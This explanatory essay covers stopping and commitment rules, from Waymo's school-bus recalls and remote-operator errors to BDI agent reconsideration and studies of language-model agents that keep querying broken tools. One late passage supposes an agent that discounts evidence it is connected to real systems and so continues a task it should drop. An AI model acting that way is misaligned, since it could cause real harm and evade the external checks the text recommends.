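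In December 2025, Waymo filed recall 25E084, which covered 3,067 vehicles. That August, Waymo had changed how its software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. After the change, a car yielding to a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way.

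The car could thus detect the flashing lights correctly and still drive on, because a second goal outweighed the first. The software was also wrong to judge that the car was holding up the bus. A bus driver who has the stop arm out isn't trying to move, so the arm was strong evidence that the car wasn't in the way.

The school-bus latch described earlier would not have depended on the new predictions, because it releases only when the lights are off and the arm has folded. The fix is close to that latch, since the software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on.

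The bus's lights flash, so a single camera frame can show them dark, and a passing truck can hide the stop arm. The car should move only after it has clearly seen the lights dark and the arm folded for a second or two. If it loses sight of the bus, it should stay stopped, just as the stall warning on Air France 447 should have kept sounding when its data disappeared.

A strict latch would also keep the car stopped in front of an ambulance. A designer can allow an exception, but it should require evidence of an ambulance, such as a siren, and the car should make room without passing the bus.

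Waymo's recall report says that no collisions resulted from this behaviour and lists 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November.

### When a person gives the wrong answer

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, after the fix. The car, travelling in the opposite direction to the bus, was the first vehicle to stop for it. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

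The car stood still and asked a person, as Koopman recommends after a collision, but one mistaken word was enough to let it move off.

A single answer from a remote agent may not be enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software gives a 90% probability that the bus's signals are on, and that remote agents are wrong 2% of the time when asked whether they are. After one "No", the probability is still about 16%, far too high to drive past children. A second, independent "No" would lower it to 0.4%. But two agents watching the same unclear video would tend to make the same mistake, so it may be better to wait until the view improves or the bus drives away.

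Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four before the Waymo car and one behind it. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not determined the cause.

### Incidents after the fix

In November 2025 Austin's school district (Austin ISD) wrote to Waymo that its bus cameras had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 times a week. Five of those passes came after Waymo said in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may not yet have had the update, because Waymo was still rolling it out.

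The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it considered its fixes sufficient. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 illegal passes by mid-January. That was five more in about eight weeks, some of them holidays, which suggests that the rate had fallen but the problem remained.

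On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, which examines whether a recall remedy works and is not a finding that it failed. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo completed the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and will look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

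The cars may have improved even if most of the incidents came after the fix, because the period after it was much longer. The update was completed eight weeks after the first known incident, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year later, after roughly 35 more school weeks. Even if the weekly rate had fallen by two thirds, the later period would still contain more incidents. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

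The later incidents may also have other causes. The recall fixed a conflict between two goals, but in Austin on 12 January a person gave a wrong answer, which an update to the rule about priority vehicles could not have prevented.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) includes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the car and report it, so citations can fall faster than illegal passes.

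Critics doubt that improvement is the right measure. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, calls Waymo's record at stopping for school buses "shockingly bad" compared with human drivers' and notes that a company that starts far behind can improve a lot and still fall short.

In November 2026 Waymo issued another recall for cars that left a stop too early. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, because they could move off when a police officer's hand signals required them to stay stopped. Waymo had fixed the software before it filed the recall.

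An officer's stop signal is harder to latch than a school bus's. The officer may lower an arm, turn to face other traffic or disappear behind a van, and none of these means the car may go. To move off safely, the car would need a new signal to proceed, or good evidence that the officer has left and the normal traffic lights apply again.

### The case against waiting

Stopped robotaxis also cause harm. Before the October 2023 crash, San Francisco officials had repeatedly complained that Cruise's cars blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews. In August 2023, a line of stalled Cruise cars held up traffic in the North Beach district. Koopman suggests this criticism may have led Cruise to design its cars to clear the lane quickly after a collision.

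Blocking a lane may only annoy other drivers, but it can be fatal if it delays an ambulance. If an ambulance behind the car makes a one-minute wait a hundred times as harmful, the earlier threshold for moving rises from 0.01% to 1%. Even then, a car that has just hit a pedestrian it can no longer find should stay where it is, though one that has clipped a wing mirror should probably move.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo's response differed from Cruise's. According to the NTSB, a human remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

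Waiting for a person works less well when many cars need help at once. According to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, Waymo had to take its cars off the road during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 because they couldn't handle the loss of working traffic lights. Suppose 300 cars stop at dark traffic lights and each needs a person's answer before it moves. Ten human operators who take 30 seconds per question would need 15 minutes to reach the last car, and by then many of the first cars would be waiting at another junction.

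Collisions rarely happen to hundreds of cars in the same minute, so a fleet can have every car wait for a person before moving off after one. Dark traffic lights can stop many cars at once, so the software needs a rule for moving off that it can apply itself, such as treating the junction as an all-way stop and taking its turn. If a car has no connection after a collision, it should stay put with its hazard lights on, because firefighters can move it once they have looked underneath.

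## Software agents that keep or drop their plans, from 1991 simulations to language models

A program working through a long task, such as planning a trip or answering a research question, has to decide repeatedly whether to continue with its plan. It could rethink the plan whenever new information arrives, but rethinking takes time, and the situation may change before it has finished.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions help people avoid this constant rethinking. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting stops weighing up what else she could do that afternoon. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and makes her other plans assuming she will be there. She can also leave details open, such as whether to pay by card for a book she means to buy on the way. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack,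 1988) turned the idea into a design for software agents.

In their design, a *compatibility filter* checks each new option and discards it if it conflicts with the agent's current plans. An *override* keeps a conflicting option under consideration if it meets one of a set of conditions, such as signs of a serious threat. The agent then deliberates, weighing the option against the plan, and may still keep the plan. A conflicting option can therefore lead to four outcomes.

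| | Deliberation would change the plan | Deliberation would not change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deliberates | Useful change of plan | Wasted thinking |
| The agent carries on | Missed opportunity or threat | Thinking saved |

Deliberation that doesn't change the plan resembles a false alarm, and overlooking an opportunity or threat resembles a miss, so the one-shot rule applies here too. If deliberating reduces utility by 1 unit and a change of plan adds 20 on average, the agent should deliberate when the chance of a change is above 5%. An agent that reconsiders too readily gets no benefit from having plans, and one that doesn't reconsider readily enough ignores important events.

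Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the override also has to take much less computation than deliberation. Suppose 100 conflicting options arrive in a day and deliberating about each one takes 1 unit of computation. A test that takes 0.1 units per option and passes ten of them on to deliberation reduces the total from 100 to 20. If the test takes 0.95 units, the total rises to 105, which is more than deliberating about every option would take. A test that uses little computation will sometimes be wrong, because a test that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary.

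Cariani considers earlier proposals for the override either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. He proposes instead that the agent reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to check. For example, a traveller with tickets for a Broadway musical might reconsider on hearing that a favourite artist is playing at home that night, without first fully comparing the two evenings.

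### Conditions for dropping a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it may drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, summarise two kinds:

- An agent with a *fanatical* commitment keeps its goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible.
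- An agent with a *relativized* commitment may also drop the goal when it believes that some other specified condition holds.

Suppose an agent has the goal of booking a hotel for a conference, and the organisers cancel the conference. A fanatical agent will still book the room, because a room is still available. An agent with a relativized commitment will drop the goal if its designer listed cancellation as a condition for dropping it. Otherwise, it will also book the room.

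Both kinds of commitment last until the agent's own beliefs end them, so they depend on those beliefs being right. An agent will stop too soon if it wrongly believes it has finished, and will never stop if its task is impossible but it never recognises this.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulation for testing how much an agent should reconsider its plans. The agent moves around a grid, delivering tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at rates set by the experimenter. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare *bold* agents, which carry out their whole plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity.

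Their experiments showed that commitment could improve an agent's performance. Later work with the same two kinds of agent showed that the benefit depends on how fast the world changes and how long planning takes. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge (2001) tested them on a 20-by-20 grid where an agent only had to reach holes before they disappeared. A hole lasted 600 time units on average. The experimenters varied the number of time units that passed per agent step from 1 to 80, and the time planning took from zero to four steps.

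When planning took no time, the bold agent scored higher in slow worlds, and the cautious agent scored higher once the world changed by more than about 28 units per step. At that rate a typical hole lasts about 21 steps, so a bold agent can spend many of its moves walking towards a hole that has already disappeared.

Planning that took four time steps hurt the cautious agent's performance most, because the agent planned again after every move and so moved in only one step out of five. In 21 steps, it could move about four squares.

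In a larger experiment, the benefit of commitment rose and then fell as the world changed faster. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The agents also had to keep themselves fueled and stockpile tiles, which gave them more to think about. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed at every rate, and the difference was statistically significant except in the slowest and fastest worlds.

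When the world changes slowly, an agent that often reconsiders its plans still has time to finish most of its tasks. As the world changes faster, thinking uses up more of the available time, and commitment becomes more valuable. When the world changes very fast, the agent can complete only a few tasks, so passing over a better one does more harm. Pollack's least committed agent never overtook the most committed one, but thinking always took time in those experiments. Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent pulled ahead when planning took no time.

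### An agent that calculates when to think again

A designer who doesn't know how fast the world will change can't choose between a bold and a cautious agent in advance. Schut and Wooldridge therefore built an adaptive agent that makes the choice at every step. They used a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action with its own value:

value of deliberating = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time it takes.

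The agent deliberates if this value is positive, and otherwise takes the next step in its plan.

In Tileworld they replaced the calculation with a simple comparison. The agent knows the distance to its chosen hole, the average distance to a square on the grid, and how often new holes appear. It deliberates when

distance to the chosen hole > average distance / expected number of new holes since it last deliberated.

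Suppose the average distance is 10 squares and the agent expects two new holes to have appeared. It will reconsider only if its chosen hole is more than 5 squares away. The rule makes the agent more committed as it gets closer to its goal. It also takes little computation, as an override should, but a rule about distances to holes is useless in most other tasks.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat the other two at every rate of change. When planning took four steps, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

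The agent also reconsidered more often when planning took longer. That seems backwards, since the difficulty of changing plans is usually a reason to change less often, as in models of switching costs. Schut and Wooldridge's explanation is that more can change while the agent is planning. But their Tileworld rule counts only the new holes, not what the agent loses by spending time on planning. A rule that included both might have made the agent more committed.

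The agent was also given the true rates at which holes appeared, and these never changed during a run. An agent in an unfamiliar setting would have to estimate those rates first.

### Language models and the value of one more query

An agent built on a language model faces the same choice when it searches documents, runs commands or asks the user questions before answering. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the standard value-of-information rule to such agents. Like the rule for waiting for another video frame, it weighs the expected benefit of more evidence against the drawbacks of gathering it. The agent takes the evidence-gathering action with the largest net benefit, and commits now if none is worthwhile.

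They point out that this rule can rank only the actions available to the agent. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube can turn the whole cube to see its hidden faces, but an agent that can see only one face gains nothing by studying it for longer. An agent may need to search for missing evidence, rearrange the evidence it already has, or run a test that produces new evidence. For example, a software agent that keeps rereading an error message might learn more by changing one setting and running the program again.

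### When enough answers agree

A language model can give different answers each time it is asked the same question, and the most common answer is often more accurate than the answer from a single attempt. Each attempt takes computing time, so the software needs a rule for when to stop asking. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, stop when the probability that the most common answer so far is the model's most likely answer reaches a chosen level, 1 − δ.

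With only two possible answers, this is Wald's sequential test. If the more likely answer comes up 70% of the time and δ is 1%, the leader must be ahead by 6, as in the earlier example with votes from video frames.

The exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of answers grows. The software may be able to estimate from similar questions that the most likely answer usually comes up half the time and the next one a fifth of the time, but it can't tell which answer is which. It would therefore have to consider every way of matching the answers to those probabilities, and with 20 answers there are more than two billion billion ways to do this.

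Huang and colleagues proved that three counts are enough: one for the leader, one for the runner-up and one for all other answers combined. If the software knows the probabilities, the average number of attempts approaches the best possible as δ approaches zero. It is then roughly

ln(1/δ) / [(p₁ − p₂) × ln(p₁/p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely answers. For 50%, 20% and δ = 1%, the formula gives 17 attempts. In simulations with eight possible answers, the average was 18.

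| What the software uses | Average attempts | Found the most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| An existing rule that doesn't use the probabilities | 44.1 | 100.0% |
| The leader's count and the total | 22.4 | 99.5% |
| The leader, the runner-up and the rest | 18.1 | 99.2% |
| Every count | 18.1 | 99.2% |

The reduction in attempts is smaller when the software has to learn the probabilities from other questions. On a test of common-sense reasoning with the level set at 99%, three language models needed 23% to 32% fewer attempts with the three-count rule than with the existing rule. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

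At 95%, the rule stopped after a single attempt for two of the models, because a first answer had so often been the most likely one on earlier questions. Stopping this early saves computing time but leaves the software with no evidence about whether the current question is unusual.

Unlike with video frames, the software can draw each answer independently of the last, but all the answers share the model's mistakes. In the same test, the most common answer was right 87.6% of the time, while the right answer was among the top two 93.3% of the time. When the model's most common answer is wrong, further attempts only make the software more confident in it, just as extra frames would if a shadow looked like a pedestrian from every angle.

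### Training a model to stop asking questions

A model that interviews patients must determine when it has enough information for a diagnosis. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to make that decision.

They started with 1,233 diagnosis problems and had another model simulate conversations between doctors and patients. After each answer, they measured how often a separate model could make the right diagnosis from the conversation so far. The training then used pairs of examples:

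1. They found a question and answer that raised the success rate by at least 50%, and labelled the conversation "stop" at that point.
2. They replaced that last question with another one, so that the success rate was below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue".
3. A language model wrote an explanation for each label, and the model in training learned to give such explanations before deciding.

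The two conversations in a pair are equally long and almost identical, so the model can't learn to stop just because a conversation is long. A model trained on ordinary examples seems to have learned to do that, as it became more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. The untrained model rarely stopped.

The model trained on pairs made better use of its questions than the other two models, and it did better than asking a fixed number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on 200 skin problems, a subject outside its training, but the other two models did worse there than asking a fixed number. A similar method worked for mathematics, where the model could stop whenever its reasoning changed strategy. It solved more competition problems while writing less.

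The contribution of the written explanations is less clear. Liu and colleagues made new pairs from held-out conversations and asked each model to choose between "stop" and "continue". The untrained model was right 57% of the time. Training on pairs raised this to 85% without explanations, but only to 66% with them. However, the explanations made the model's decisions steadier from one turn to the next. The researchers also found signs that the model's internal data separated the two cases more reliably, but that comparison used only about 30 test conversations.

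### Agents that judge a source useless and keep using it

A model can also carry on after judging that it should stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' judgements of their search results separately from their next actions.

The agents answered questions that required combining two facts. Each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts. An agent could take up to eight actions, each of which was a search of the collection, a keyword lookup or an answer. The researchers made the search tool fail by having it return paragraphs from other questions' collections. The failure affected every result, only the first one, two or three results, every result from the third onwards, or none. An agent would therefore do badly if it always gave up immediately or never gave up.

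After each result, the software copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The software left this exchange out of the original conversation, so the question couldn't affect what the agent did there.

The study tested seven agents: four open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, a model trained specifically to search. The agents whose judgements the researchers recorded called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered one question out of 292 and otherwise searched until it ran out of actions.

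Continuing to call the tool was usually a mistake. When the software made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after five useless results, the model was right on 114 of 284 questions, because it often remembered enough to answer without the tool. When the software didn't intervene, the model answered only one of them. The three smallest models succeeded 15% to 17% of the time if they answered at that point, and at most 7% if they continued.

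### What makes an agent stop

An agent may stop because the evidence is poor or because time is running out, and its success rate doesn't distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared agents at the same step. They took the share that answered when every result so far had been useless, and subtracted the share that answered when the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. The difference is zero for an agent that stops because time is running out, and positive for one that stops because useless results have accumulated.

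For the four open models, the value was between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative value may be reasonable, because an agent with a useful result has more reason to answer. In a separate analysis that accounted for this, each further useless result still made the three smallest models slightly less likely to answer.

The researchers then gave the agents more information.

- Told that they could answer from memory, two of the small models hardly changed. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but often too early. When the tool was going to recover after three failures, it answered before seeing a single real result on 55% of questions.
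- Told how many actions they had, the small models mostly answered on the last one. When the researchers doubled the limit from 8 to 16, the models moved their answers to the sixteenth action. They made about twice as many searches with a broken tool and did no better.
- Told to answer after five useless results in a row, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed the rule only partly, and the other two open models did not follow it.
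- Shown a running count of their useless results, the small models still didn't base their decision to stop on it.

Not knowing the rule or losing count therefore explained only part of the agents' problem. They also did poorly when a second, slower search tool was available. The two Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by the fourth action, and its success rate fell to 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

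### Turning the judgement into a stop

Zhang and colleagues' most effective method for making agents stop based on the evidence took the decision away from them. Once an agent had judged five results in a row useless, the surrounding software removed every action except giving an answer. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the six patterns of tool failure.

| Agent | Left alone | Told its limit | Stopped by the software | Both |
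|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |
| Search-R1 | 40.3% | – | 42.7% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | – | 59.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | – | 65.3% | – |

The rule raised every agent's score, although the gain for Claude Sonnet 5, tested on only 100 questions, was not statistically significant. Telling an agent its action limit sometimes worked as well or better. The software's rule has the advantage of not depending on that limit. If a tool is broken, the rule stops the agent after five useless results, whether the agent has 8 actions or 16.

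Much of the gain came from making agents answer before they ran out of actions. When the researchers replaced the agents' judgements with random ones, keeping the share of "useless" verdicts the same, the score fell by only 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. A simple program that labelled a result useless if it shared few words with the question did about as well as the agents. The judgements still matter when a tool may recover, because the software uses them to determine when to let the agent continue.

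The results held on 300 new questions. On a second task, checking whether a claim was true, the rule raised the score by 13 to 20 percentage points. A random guess is right half the time on this task, so an agent gains a lot just by answering.

### Choosing and resetting the count

The limit of five suited this experiment, in which tools that could recover did so after at most three failures. Zhang and colleagues warn that the rule can make an agent give up just before a slower tool recovers.

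Bayes' rule can help a designer choose how many useless results an agent should accept before it gives up on a tool. In an invented example, a search tool is broken 20% of the time, and a working tool returns something useful on 40% of searches. The probability that the tool is broken is 76% after five useless results and 94% after eight. Five may be too few if answering without the tool is risky, but two or three may be enough if the agent probably knows the answer already.

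The count also restarts whenever the agent judges a result useful. This makes sense if the judgement is right, because a useful result shows that the tool was working. But a wrong judgement also erases the count, as missed heartbeats did in the defibrillators that required an unbroken run. In this study, the count also restarted when the software couldn't read a judgement, which happened with 3.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's judgements.

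Agents make such mistakes more often when bad results look relevant. In a harder test, the tool returned the right pages with the important facts removed, and agents called them useless between 76% and 97% of the time. If an agent is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it needs 5.5 results on average to call five in a row useless. At 76%, it needs 12.3, more than the eight actions it has. In that test, telling agents their limit worked better than the software's rule. The rule would be less fragile if a result judged useful lowered the count by one or two instead of resetting it to zero.

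The software can't help when the agent's judgement is wrong. Suppose an agent is told that it is working in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to real systems. If it discounts evidence that its surroundings are real, it will carry on with a task that it should drop. Its commitment should last only while the setting is simulated, and something other than the agent's own judgement should check that condition.

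### Stopping too early, and what newer models do better

In Zhang and colleagues' study, longer reasoning did not solve the problem, and sometimes made models stop too early instead of too late. When its tool was broken, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with it off. Answering from memory was often sensible, but when the tool started working again after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

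Training a model to search didn't teach it when to stop either. When its search tool was broken, Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions, and kept searching until it ran out of actions on 45%. Its chance of answering at any given step did not rise as failed searches accumulated.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that, without help, based its decisions to stop partly on the evidence. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had been failing from the start than if it had begun failing at the third result. The finding that agents ignore their own judgements therefore applies less to Sonnet 5 than to the smaller models. But it still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the software's rule would have stopped it. With a tool that never recovered, the rule raised its success rate from 40% to 51%. The study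 didn't test stronger models, so it can't show whether the remaining gap closes as models improve.

### Is stated confidence good enough to trigger a stop?

In most of these tests, a model's assessment of a single search result was reliable enough to trigger a stop, unlike its estimate of its own chance of success.

Zhang and colleagues asked the agents how likely they were to succeed if they answered immediately and if they continued. When a tool was broken, Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, and Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B underestimated its chances if it answered immediately. A stopping rule based on these estimates would tend to stop Qwen2.5-7B too early and the other two too late.

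The agents also didn't act on their own estimates. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points in the tests, but it answered at 32 of them. Software could act on the estimates instead, as it did with the judgements, but only if the estimates were accurate.

A consistent error would be easy to correct. If a model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, a designer who wants 70% can set the threshold at 90%. Elkan's advice to find the working threshold by experiment covers this case. Correction is harder when the same figure means different things in different situations. If a stated 90% means 95% when a search tool works and 40% when it is broken, no single threshold suits both.

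Agreement between repeated answers gives a measure of confidence that doesn't rely on the model's own estimate. In Huang and colleagues' common-sense test, with the confidence level set to 99%, the method chose the model's most likely answer 98.6% to 99.6% of the time, but the chosen answers were correct only 86% to 89% of the time. A designer who took 99% as the chance of being right would expect one mistake in 100 questions and get more than ten.

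Training can make stated confidence more useful. In one CaRT experiment, a model learned to state its confidence as a percentage, based on the measured success rates, and stopped when that percentage reached 80%. It did slightly better than a model trained the same way without percentages. Adding percentages to the full method, which uses paired conversations and explanations, did not significantly improve results.
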